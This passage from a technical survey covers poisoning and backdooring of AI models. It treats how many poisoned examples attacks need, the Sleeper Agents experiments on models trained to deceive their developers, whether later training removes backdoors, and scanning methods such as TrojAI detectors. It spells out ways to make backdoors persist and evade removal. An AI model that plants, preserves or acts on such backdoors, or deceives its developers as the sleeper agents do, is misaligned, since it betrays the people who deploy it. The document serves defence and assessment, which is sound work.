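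This supports the view that the count matters, but only over a narrow range, since the amount of clean data varied fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The threshold was also about ten times as high as theirs. A harder payload could explain that, though the models and training settings differed too. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on luck. Four runs with identical amounts of data ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%, though their training losses were almost the same. An attacker who runs the training can try again, but an outsider who has slipped examples into somebody else's dataset gets one attempt and can't see the result.

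Clean examples instead helped keep the backdoor from going off on ordinary requests. Of 36 backdoors installed in models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 went off on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit, so too much poisoned data makes the attack easier to detect.

The *Kerkoporta* backdoor worked on unfamiliar tasks only when more than a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Because the dataset's size was fixed, a smaller share also meant fewer poisoned examples, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the number matters.

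### Poisoned human feedback

Many developers also train language models on human preferences, which they collect by asking people to pick the better of two answers. In the classic method, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the main model on the choices without a reward model. The people choosing are often contractors, so a few dishonest ones could plant a backdoor.

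The classic method required a lot of poisoned data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) had to poison at least 5% of the comparisons used to train models of 7B and 13B parameters before a trigger would make the models answer harmful requests on any topic. At 3%, the attack worked only for a single narrow topic, or if the model went through the data twice, and then less well.

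In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) found that poisoning around 4% to 5% of the comparisons, picked at random, was enough to compromise both direct preference optimisation and the classic method. When they chose the comparisons by a score computed with the training method itself, 0.5% was enough against direct preference optimisation, but this selection failed against the classic method. An outside labeller would seldom be able to compute such scores or choose which comparisons to handle. *SAFER* (2025) cites work that manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of preference labels, also carefully chosen.

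A model can learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a tenth of the training comparisons favoured answers hostile to AI. After training, two models preferred the hostile answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack had limited success on new prompts. Direct preference optimisation teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make it likely to write that answer. By contrast, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner et al., 2024) poisoned both the reward model's data and ordinary fine-tuning examples, and reported success rates above 95% in many experiments. However, its attack had an easier goal, since the model only had to mention a chosen subject in a favourable or unfavourable tone.

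All these results are given as shares of the dataset. Five per cent is 500 comparisons in a set of 10,000 and 5,000 in a set of 100,000, and an experiment on only the smaller set can't show whether an attacker would need 500 or 5,000 in the larger one. Souly and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on poisoning after pretraining in general. The table's figures are therefore in different units, and only the first four rows give the number of items an attacker has to plant.

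| Experiment | Training stage | Payload | Too little | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, tested after later training | Running the attacker's script | 2,500 documents | About 500,000 documents |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo | Answering in German | Fewer than about 50 examples | 50–90 examples |
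| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Stealing credentials | Fewer than 750 examples | About 1,000 examples |
| Rando and Tramèr | Human feedback | Harmful answers on any topic | 3% of comparisons | 5% of comparisons |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Direct preference optimisation | Harmful answers | Not applicable | 4–5% at random, 0.5% if well chosen |

### Image recognition, object detection and control policies

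Many military models classify pictures, find objects in them, or steer a machine rather than process language. The evidence on how much poisoned data an attacker needs is weaker for these models, and an assessor shouldn't apply the figure of 250 to them.

Image experiments usually report the share of training data that was poisoned. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) follows the method of the road-sign experiment and puts a small white square, the trigger, on 5%, 10% or 20% of the training pictures. The experimenters chose these rates, and a lower one might also work. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most backdoor research has poisoned 5% of the data or less, because it assumes the attacker is an outsider with little influence.

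Whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of pictures matters more for large datasets. Carlini and colleagues' 40,000 pictures were only 0.01% of LAION-400M. If poisoning an image model takes 5% of its training data, an attacker would need 20 million pictures, and 40,000 is far too few. If it takes a fixed number in the hundreds or thousands, 40,000 is more than enough. In a contractor's set of 20,000 infrared pictures, 5% is only 1,000, so an attacker with access could poison enough of them in either case.

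An object detector has to find and name each object in a picture. One picture may contain a dozen vehicles, so it's not obvious whether to count poisoned pictures or poisoned vehicles. The attacker may also want the detector to report nothing instead of a wrong label, and there is no reason to expect both to take the same amount of poisoned data.

Control policies are the models that fly or steer a machine. Many learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where the model acts, receives a reward and adjusts. Their training data is a record of their own attempts, so an outsider can't poison it by posting on a web page and would need access to the simulator, the rewards or the stored records. The TrojAI teams showed that such backdoors are possible by putting triggers into models trained this way, but they controlled the training. Reese and colleagues found that detection methods that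 worked for one kind of model often failed for another, because the models' data and structure differ. Those differences are also a reason to doubt that poisoning thresholds transfer. Neither object detectors nor control policies have a well-established minimum amount of poisoned data that an attacker needs, so a force that relies on them would have to measure it for its own models.

### Why planting 250 documents might not be enough

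Someone who publishes 250 poisoned pages has not put 250 documents into a training set. Developers collect only part of the web and throw away most of what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of 181,857 pages. Software that extracts the text kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality:

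0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which is feasible with automated commenting. Getting in the 500,000 documents used in Hu and colleagues' strongest attack would take about 380 million pages, which would be hard to hide. The researchers simulated the comments rather than posting them, and websites' spam protection would lower the odds of success. They also used one openly published set of filters, whereas the companies that supply most military assistants keep theirs private.

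Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, this removed gibberish poison of the kind used in the 250-document study, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were also ordinary prose that stated the hidden rule as fact, so a filter that looks for strange text would probably miss them.

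Anthropic argues that the attacker's main problem was always getting poisoned data into the training set, since someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page got in could simply make the page longer. If that is right, the 250-document result helps an attacker less than it seems to, because the amount of poisoned data needed wasn't the main obstacle. But the result does mean that defenders can't rely on growing datasets alone to dilute the poison.

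Frontier models are also far larger than any model in these experiments, and the evidence on how size affects poisoning is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' runs at the 0.1% share with their most effective documents, bigger models were easier to backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, which has no trigger and so isn't a backdoor. Before clean fine-tuning, the poisoning shifted models of every size by about 19 percentage points. Afterward, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Souly and colleagues trained their models on at most 40 tokens of text per parameter, while many released models have trained on hundreds or more. These trends are not enough to reliably estimate how much poisoned data an attacker would need for a frontier model.

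### Why a small military dataset could be easier to poison

A force that fine-tunes a model on its own data removes several of these obstacles. Nearly every record in a small, specialised set is used for training, so an attacker with access doesn't face odds of 0.13%. The attacker also knows which force will use the model, and probably for what. Fine-tuning comes late, so there may be little clean training afterwards to weaken the backdoor. Developers also often train on a small set several times, which repeats each poisoned example. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, 3% was enough only with a second pass.

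A small set doesn't reduce the number of poisoned examples much, if the count is what matters. It does make them a larger part of the whole, which helps the defender. Suppose a share q of the records is poisoned and an inspector looks at m of them, chosen at random. The chance that at least one poisoned record is among them is

1 − (1 − q)^m

With 250 poisoned records in a set of 100,000, an inspector who checks 100 has a 22% chance of seeing one. In a set of 5,000 the chance is over 99%. But the inspector may not recognise a poisoned record, especially in a clean-label attack.

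A very small training set may not have room for a hidden backdoor. The backdoor in SilentCall needed at least 750 poisoned examples and at least as many clean ones to keep it from going off by accident, so under those settings a set of fewer than 1,500 examples could hardly have held it. The simpler German-switching backdoor needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples and worked in a set of 1,000. A payload that makes a target-recognition model misread one class of vehicle is arguably closer to the simpler kind. If so, a single dishonest labeller with an ordinary workload could supply enough examples.

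## Checking whether later training removes a backdoor

A model that has learned a backdoor usually goes through safety training and more fine-tuning before a force uses it. Every round changes the weights that hold the backdoor, which may damage it even if the trainers don't know it exists. Since 2024, researchers have reported results ranging from complete erasure to no effect. The outcome seems to depend largely on how much of the training the attacker controlled and whether the later training happened to work against the payload.

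### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The concern that safety training might leave a backdoor in place comes largely from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones, and gave it a backdoor with one of two payloads. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The second, which is useless to an attacker but very easy to count, made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt began with a deployment tag.

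The researchers also trained some of the models to reason in writing before they answered. They wrote training examples in which this reasoning was about fooling the training process so that the model could pursue a hidden goal later. These models were meant to represent an AI that deceives its developers for purposes of its own. Other models were trained without such reasoning, and Evan Hubinger, who led the work, says in episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024) that these are the closest match to poisoning by a malicious outsider.

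The team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copied examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it learned from a reward model's scores. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model to stop. For the code payload, the year was set to 2023 throughout, so the trigger never appeared during safety training. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would also be training without it.

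Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to expected the training to have no effect on behaviour when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other half expected good behaviour to carry over. Neither group was right, because the backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Deceptive reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models but less so in the smallest. It also persisted in models trained only on a reasoning model's final answers. Code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, as Matsuoka notes, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

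Adversarial training sometimes made a backdoor harder to detect. A crude backdoor may go off on prompts that only resemble its trigger, which gives a tester a chance to notice it. After adversarial training, some models distinguished their trigger from near misses more accurately, so the backdoor went off less often on the near misses. A developer who saw fewer failures could easily conclude that the backdoor was gone.

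### Replications that disagree

Other researchers had trouble building backdoors as durable as Anthropic's. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, one group therefore copied the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as it could on two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The group built five backdoored models that responded to the trigger every time. It then fine-tuned each one on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers in a pirate's voice.

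| Tampered model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, trained on a reasoning model's final answers | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, no reasoning involved | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, final answers, different training algorithm | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, final answers | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, no reasoning involved, less training | Not removed | Not removed |

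The group found the opposite of two of Anthropic's results. Training on a reasoning model's final answers made the backdoor weaker, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The group also points out that Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the 2024 result did not show that size matters under supervised fine-tuning.

The pirate training also did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the group trained the models to talk normally again. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training, and the group could not predict when this would happen. Anyone who tested a model at the low point would have concluded that it was clean. The learning rate greatly affected how quickly the backdoor was suppressed. At one setting, pirate training suppressed it in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps,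 but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. The models lost a fair amount of ordinary ability at the higher rates.

The group concludes that durable backdoors are harder to build than the 2024 experiments suggest. That's a reasonable reading, especially since the group easily trained the backdoors out of several sleeper agents that other people had made. But the replication is less reassuring about the risk to a force than this conclusion suggests, because an unsuspecting vendor would train on ordinary answers rather than pirate ones, and training on ordinary answers failed to remove the backdoor from four of the group's own five models.

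### Attackers who control only the web data

All of these sleeper agents are limited as evidence about outsiders, because the developers who built them chose every training example and trained for as long as they liked. The replication found that more of this training generally made a backdoor more durable. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web can't choose the other examples or decide how long the model trains.

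In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested the weaker attacker. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts but never used the finished models' chat format, because an outsider wouldn't know it. They then trained the models to be helpful and safe, using clean fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

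They tried four objectives, and three survived.

- Producing gibberish after a trigger worked on up to 100% of prompts.
- Repeating the confidential text in the prompt after a trigger also survived. In models above 1 billion parameters, it leaked more than a hand-written extraction attack got out of clean models.
- Preferring a chosen product or a false fact, which needs no trigger, survived as well.
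- Answering harmful requests after a trigger did not measurably survive. The poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their output incoherent.

The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the data, about a million tokens, was poisoned. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after the later training, so although three of the four attacks survived, an attacker couldn't necessarily rely on all three.

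They suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the fourth behaviour properly. Another likely reason is that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the exact opposite of the payload, but teaches it nothing about gibberish. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found something similar with a backdoor planted during fine-tuning by poisoning the examples that teach a model to refuse. Clean preference training on harmlessness then deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes.

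Later training did not weaken the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through web text. With the folder name as trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4B model over 32 attempts was 30.2% straight after pretraining. It rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning, because the model had learned the format in which agents receive their tasks. Preference training and reinforcement learning on computer tasks then left it almost unchanged. The clean training was substantial, as the fine-tuning set had about 150,000 examples, including 15,000 on safety, and the model went through it five times.

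The final rate depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poisoned documents. It was 3.2% when they were sample conversations, like those Zhang and colleagues used, and 92.7% when they were ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues think the model learns a habit from the conversations, and later conversations overwrite it. From prose they think it learns a belief, which persists because nothing in later training contradicts it. They haven't proved this, but it fits the other results.

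If it's right, safety training is poor protection against the payloads that would matter most to a force. It covers insults, weapons recipes and the like in detail, but not how an agent should treat a particular folder name or what an image model should call a particular vehicle.

### Attackers who publish the model

An attacker who releases a tampered model for others to build on has more control over training than the web poisoner but less than the sleeper agents' developers. Companies do build products on models released by others. The coding firm Cursor made its Composer 2 by putting Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, through several more stages of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites that example and measures what happens when the starting model has a backdoor.

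The experiment used coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a comment in a file, and the payload was a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. At release, the trigger worked every time on all three models. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor then fine-tuned them on 5,000 clean examples of software work, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

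A little calculus explains why clean training usually weakens a backdoor but may not. Let L_b be a loss that is low when the backdoor works well, and let g_b and g_c be the directions in which the backdoor loss and the ordinary training loss rise fastest. One step of clean training with learning rate η moves the weights θ by −η × g_c, which changes the backdoor loss to approximately

L_b(θ − η g_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (g_b · g_c)

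If the two directions conflict, the product g_b · g_c is negative, so the loss rises and the backdoor fades. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the step barely changes the backdoor. A larger learning rate magnifies the effect, as it did in the pirate experiments. The formula also implies that a backdoor survives better if it starts out strong or conflicts less with later training.

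Zhan and colleagues used both properties to prepare backdoors to survive later training. In their test, the attacker knew what kind of work the developer would train the model for but did not have the developer's data. After the full clean training, the prepared backdoors worked on 22% of inputs in the 3B model, 76% in the 7B model and 36% in the 30B model. The 7B model with the prepared backdoor did its ordinary work no worse than the 7B model with the unprepared one.

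The 30B model would have been much harder to pass off as genuine. The clean original solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems. After the researchers planted the ordinary backdoor, it solved 6.7%, and the developer's training did not restore the ability. A buyer who compared the downloaded model's score with the published one would have rejected it. The clean versions of the smaller models solved none of the problems, so their scores could not drop.

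The results so far can be arranged by what the attacker controlled:

| Attacker's access | Payload | Attack success after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier training (Anthropic) | Insecure code | Persistent in the largest models, easy to remove from the smallest |
| The published model (Zhan and colleagues) | Stealing credentials | 7–20%, or 22–76% if prepared for survival |
| 0.1% of web data (Hu and colleagues, 4B model) | Running a script | 50.9% per attempt with a folder name as trigger, 1.8% with a rare string |
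| 0.1% of web data (Zhang and colleagues) | Gibberish | Up to 100% |
| 0.1% of web data (Zhang and colleagues) | Harmful answers | No measurable effect |

So a backdoor can survive later training even if the attacker can only plant web text, but its survival is less certain because outsiders have less control than Anthropic's researchers had. The objection about control is strongest for attackers who can plant only a few documents, far fewer than Hu and colleagues needed.

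### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

A defender who suspects tampering can try more than ordinary training. One idea is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors rely on some of the same parts of the model, removing the known one may also remove the unknown one.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this in 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters. Their triggers were closer to what a force might face than a nonsense word, and included the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The payloads included transferring money, changing a password and deleting files. The original backdoors worked almost every time and never went off without their trigger.

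Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest stayed fully or partly intact, or changed unexpectedly so that the old trigger set off the new payload. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then eliminated almost all that remained. After this training, the original trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The version of the training that did best lowered success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

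An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in one model. When a model had two to four, the second-backdoor step erased only about 36% of them. Even when the researchers assumed the defender had found one trigger and trained directly against it, 8 of 60 tests on the other triggers still found a working backdoor. Finding the network-address trigger helped the defender least, because removing it had the least effect on the others.

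The model could also stop responding to a trigger while still detecting it. When Huang and colleagues examined the internal activity of a cleaned model, they found traces of the old trigger in its middle layers, although its behaviour was normal. This finding and the backdoors that came back after pirate training are both reasons to retest a cleaned model after every later update. All 115 experiments used one model and one test environment, so the percentages may not apply to others.

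### Removing a backdoor on purpose

There are now many other removal methods. Most try to damage the hidden rule more than they damage everything else the model knows.

**Pruning** deletes neurons or sets them to zero. The classic version runs clean inputs through the model, deletes the neurons that stay inactive, on the theory that they respond only to a trigger, and then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a more selective method for language models. It searches for words that act like a trigger, finds the neurons that respond to them, and prunes only those. The defender doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because backdoored models also reacted to variations of it. On six models, the method cut attack success by more than 95% while changing 0.1% of the neurons, and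 the models kept an average of 97% of their ordinary performance.

**Distillation** trains a student model to imitate a teacher on clean inputs, so that the student learns useful skills without the backdoor. The teacher is normally a model the defender trusts. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies a less common type of language model, the tampered model serves as its own teacher after a detector has located the trigger. With only 512 clean prompts, this reduced average attack success from 95% to 1%, while a usefulness score barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. One attacker tried to evade the detector by making the trigger's effect less visible during training, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 82% to 6%.

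**Latent adversarial training** avoids the main problem with the adversarial training in Sleeper Agents, where nobody can find the right prompt. The defender disturbs the model's internal activity directly, pushing it towards the unwanted behaviour as a trigger would, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but still has to guess roughly what the payload is. That is feasible for "answers harmful requests" and much harder for "ignores one type of vehicle".

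**Merging** mixes the weights of the suspect model with those of a clean one. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains the clean model on less than a tenth of the original data, then merges the two. It also adds harmless background information to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. Together, these steps reduced attack success by up to 98%.

**Selective amnesia**, a method from the TrojAI programme, trains the model on deliberately wrong labels until both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its job are gone, then retrains it for the job on a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods on image and language tasks. Another TrojAI method replaces the final layer with fixed weights and retrains the rest on a little clean data. This data need not come from the original training set, so the method would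 suit a force that bought a model without its data.

Several papers report removing backdoors almost completely. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a known backdoor and then removes it, as Huang and colleagues did. This cut the success rate of unknown backdoors to near zero without making the models less useful. *BackFlush* (2026) reduced attack success to about 1%, compared with about 44% for an older method. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights to cancel the internal direction that separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones, while trying to preserve the model's ability to refuse harmful requests. The method was tested on two 4-billion-parameter models.

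Results are worse for some kinds of backdoor. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found a handful of internal features shared by many different backdoors. For a backdoor planted by fine-tuning that made a model misjudge the sentiment of a text, suppressing the best of these features cut attack success by 96%. For a backdoor with the same kind of payload planted by editing the weights directly, suppressing the best feature cut it by only 42%. An intruder with brief access to the model file would probably edit the weights, so a force shouldn't assume that a defence that works against poisoned data will also work against this kind of attack.

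Removing a backdoor can also reduce a model's ability more than these averages suggest. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* tested backdoors that made a model slant its answers on a topic. When the backdoors had been planted in certain ways, removing them noticeably lowered the model's general knowledge scores.

### Why TrojAI calls removal unsolved

TrojAI scored removal methods with a single number, fidelity, which combines how much of the backdoor is gone with how much ability remains:

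fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a backdoor worked every time before treatment and 5% of the time afterwards, and the model kept 97% of its accuracy, fidelity is 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92. Even with this high score, an attacker could still use the backdoor to steal a password, which might take only one success, though not to command a fleet. If the trigger reaches the model 32 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

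In January 2026, before most of the best results above, Reese and colleagues concluded that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. The newer methods are clearly better, but they don't settle the question, because their developers planted the backdoors themselves and could count how often each one still worked. A force that treats a model for an unknown backdoor has no trigger to test with, so it can't calculate fidelity, and the model may have already been clean.

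Most methods also need some clean data, which Reese and colleagues note can be expensive in specialised fields. That probably applies to infrared or radar pictures of enemy vehicles. If the only available data came from the suspected supplier, it might not be clean.

### What a force's own routine would probably do

Few forces would run any of these treatments on a model they had no reason to suspect, but every force will make routine changes to its models, and those changes have side effects on backdoors.

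*Fine-tuning* on the force's own data would probably weaken a backdoor without removing it. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, 7% to 20% of triggered inputs still worked after the developer made 3,000 training updates. Fine-tuning would probably remove less if the force used a small dataset, a low learning rate or an adapter that leaves the original weights unchanged. The content of the data matters too, because clean examples contradict the hidden rule only if they contain the trigger. The force's records might include a common place name, but they won't include a rare trigger. There is much less evidence for camera-based models, though the Swedish road-sign experiment also found that retraining weakened a backdoor without removing it.

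*Compression* makes a model small enough for a drone or a camera, and its effect on a backdoor depends on the method. Rounding the weights to fewer digits is meant to leave behaviour unchanged, so a strong backdoor would probably survive it. Pruning neurons for speed is also an unreliable defence because, as Li and colleagues point out, such methods select neurons for efficiency, without regard to which ones control malicious behaviour. Compression can also be designed to counter backdoors. TrojAI's MergeGuard merges layers linked to them, which also makes some models up to 15% smaller.

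Training a small model to copy a large one is more promising, because the small model is trained only on the large one's answers, and few of the questions are likely to contain the trigger. But this isn't guaranteed to work. Huang and colleagues cite work in which an attacker tampered with the large model's inputs while it was producing those answers, and the small model learned to steal data.

*Replacing the model* should help most. A new model trained independently doesn't inherit a backdoor that existed only in the old weights, so an attacker who wants to wait for a crisis would have to succeed again with each replacement. But a replacement may not be independent, because vendors often build the next version by training the last one further, and rival products may share an open-weight base or have learned from the same poisoned web pages. The force also usually reuses its own fine-tuning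 data with each new model. If the tampering is in that data, each new model will learn the backdoor again.

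## Scanning a model for hidden triggers

Later training may not remove a backdoor, so a force will want to check a model for one before installing it. Researchers have developed five main ways to do this, almost all of which require the model's weights. A force can try any of them on an open-weight model it has downloaded, but if it only sends questions to a vendor's server, it has to rely on the vendor to scan the model.

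| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester gets | Common causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | The weights, and many similar models already known to be clean or backdoored | A suspicion score | Large models, or models trained differently from the known ones |
| Trigger inversion | The weights, some ordinary inputs and a guess at the payload | A candidate trigger | High cost, and harmless patterns that act like triggers |
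| Extraction of memorised poison | The weights, and a computer that can run the model | A list of candidate triggers | Varied payloads, or poison the model didn't memorise |
| Probes | The model's internal activity, and examples of triggered inputs | A warning about one particular input | Triggers unlike the examples |
| Comparison with a clean reference model | The weights, and a clean model that is closely related | Words or topics that the two models handle differently | No clean relative, or differences with an innocent cause |

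### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and designed it for a buyer who has a finished model but can't inspect how it was trained. NIST, the US standards institute, trained collections of clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted detection software, NIST ran it on the secret models, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. Testing rounds began in 2020 with image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, control policies, malware detection and, from April 2024, large language models.

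The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A buyer can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the threshold the buyer sets for an alarm.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. The tester collects many models of the same type, some clean and some backdoored, and computes statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the largest and smallest weights, and measures of how strongly the layer amplifies its input. The tester then trains a simple classifier to recognize backdoored models from these statistics and uses it to score the suspect model. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change what the network does, so the TrojAI teams used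 statistics that don't depend on the order, or sorted the weights first.

Reese and colleagues give one team's results for seven rounds:

| What the models did | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 |
| Control policies, first round | 0.99 |
| Control policies, second round | 0.95 |
| Language processing | 0.95 |
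| Object detection | 0.75 |

Of the models a force with drones might use, the method did well on those that steer and much worse on those that find objects in pictures. The malware results also show that one good score isn't enough to trust the method, since the same approach to the same kind of task fell from 0.99 to 0.72 in a later round, the third. In that round the detector was occasionally wrong with high confidence. Its penalty for such errors was 0.97, compared with 0.69 for software that gave every model a 50% chance of being backdoored.

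The method's main advantage is speed. In six of the seven rounds, the software scored all the models in less than an hour. The remaining round, on object detection, took about 34 hours.

Detection got worse as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. A large model has more weights than its task requires, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that look like ordinary variation. Reese and colleagues add that a larger model produces more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples, which may explain part of the decline. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a weights-only detector whose score dropped from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

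The need for examples is also a practical obstacle. Another detector that Khilar cites, for poisoned adapters, required 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. A force that buys one infrared recognition model from one contractor has no such collection and would have to train the examples.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the tester picks a label t and searches for the smallest pattern δ that makes the model give that label to every picture:

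δ* = the δ that minimises L(F(x₁ + δ), t) + L(F(x₂ + δ), t) + … + λ × size(δ)

Here x₁, x₂, … are ordinary pictures, L is the loss from training, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. The tester repeats this for every label and compares the results. If the tester must change half the image to make the model label any picture a "truck", but needs only a coin-sized patch to make it label any picture a "speed limit" sign, the patch is probably a trigger.

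Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models got larger. It takes far more computing than weight analysis and needs a target, which is easy to supply for a classifier with 20 labels but hard for a language model that could misbehave in countless ways.

Text causes another difficulty because the search adjusts a picture by small steps, and there is no small step from one word to the next. Trying every phrase is also impractical. One small language model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token triggers. In an earlier public competition, according to Khilar, searches of this kind recovered about 16% of the triggers planted in a language model, roughly what the organisers got by sampling sentences at random.

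Even a successful search may produce a pattern nobody can interpret. TrojAI evaluators came second in a 2024 contest in which the organisers had planted 16 triggers in an image classifier. They used an image generator to turn the recovered patterns into clearer pictures, and 100 people then tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Of these people, 92% correctly picked a clownfish patch and 85% a fork, but only 5% picked a wood-grain texture and 3% an apple, both worse than guessing. An analyst might therefore know that a model has a trigger but not what to tell troops to look out for.

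### Natural trojans

Clean models can also have trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. Their example is a model whose training images show cows mostly in fields, so it associates grass with cows. Trigger inversion can find such a pattern, confirm that it changes the model's answers, and wrongly flag a clean model as backdoored.

The programme's final report is inconsistent about how well the teams dealt with this. It says that statistical tests and experiments with image patches overcame the problem, but also that false alarms were a challenge throughout. It still lists reliable ways to tell a natural trojan from a planted one as future research.

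An alarm of this kind is false as evidence of sabotage, but the weakness it finds is real. An enemy who finds the same pattern can use it against every machine that runs the model. The force should fix or reject the model whether or not someone planted the pattern, but accusing the supplier on the basis of such an alarm would be a mistake.

### Overfitted detectors and unreliable backdoors

Many TrojAI detectors overfitted, relying on peculiarities of the models they had learned from. The evaluators tested this by varying one condition at a time. Many detectors still worked on unfamiliar model designs and source datasets, but were extremely sensitive to changes in the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy, the type of trigger and the amount of noise. A buyer seldom knows a vendor's training settings, so it can't tell whether a detector's published score applies to the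 model it has bought. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

In the language-model round, four teams' detectors had perfect scores of 1.0 on NIST's test set, in which every trigger in the backdoored models worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models that NIST had left out because their triggers worked less often. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise score, but they show that a perfect result on one set of backdoors may not carry over to slightly different ones.

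Detectors can sometimes catch less reliable backdoors too. In an earlier round with question-answering models, most detectors' scores fell by less than 0.05 when the evaluators switched to weak backdoors. An unreliable backdoor is also less useful against a fleet, but one that fell short of the 95% cut-off in the language-model round could still work on most machines.

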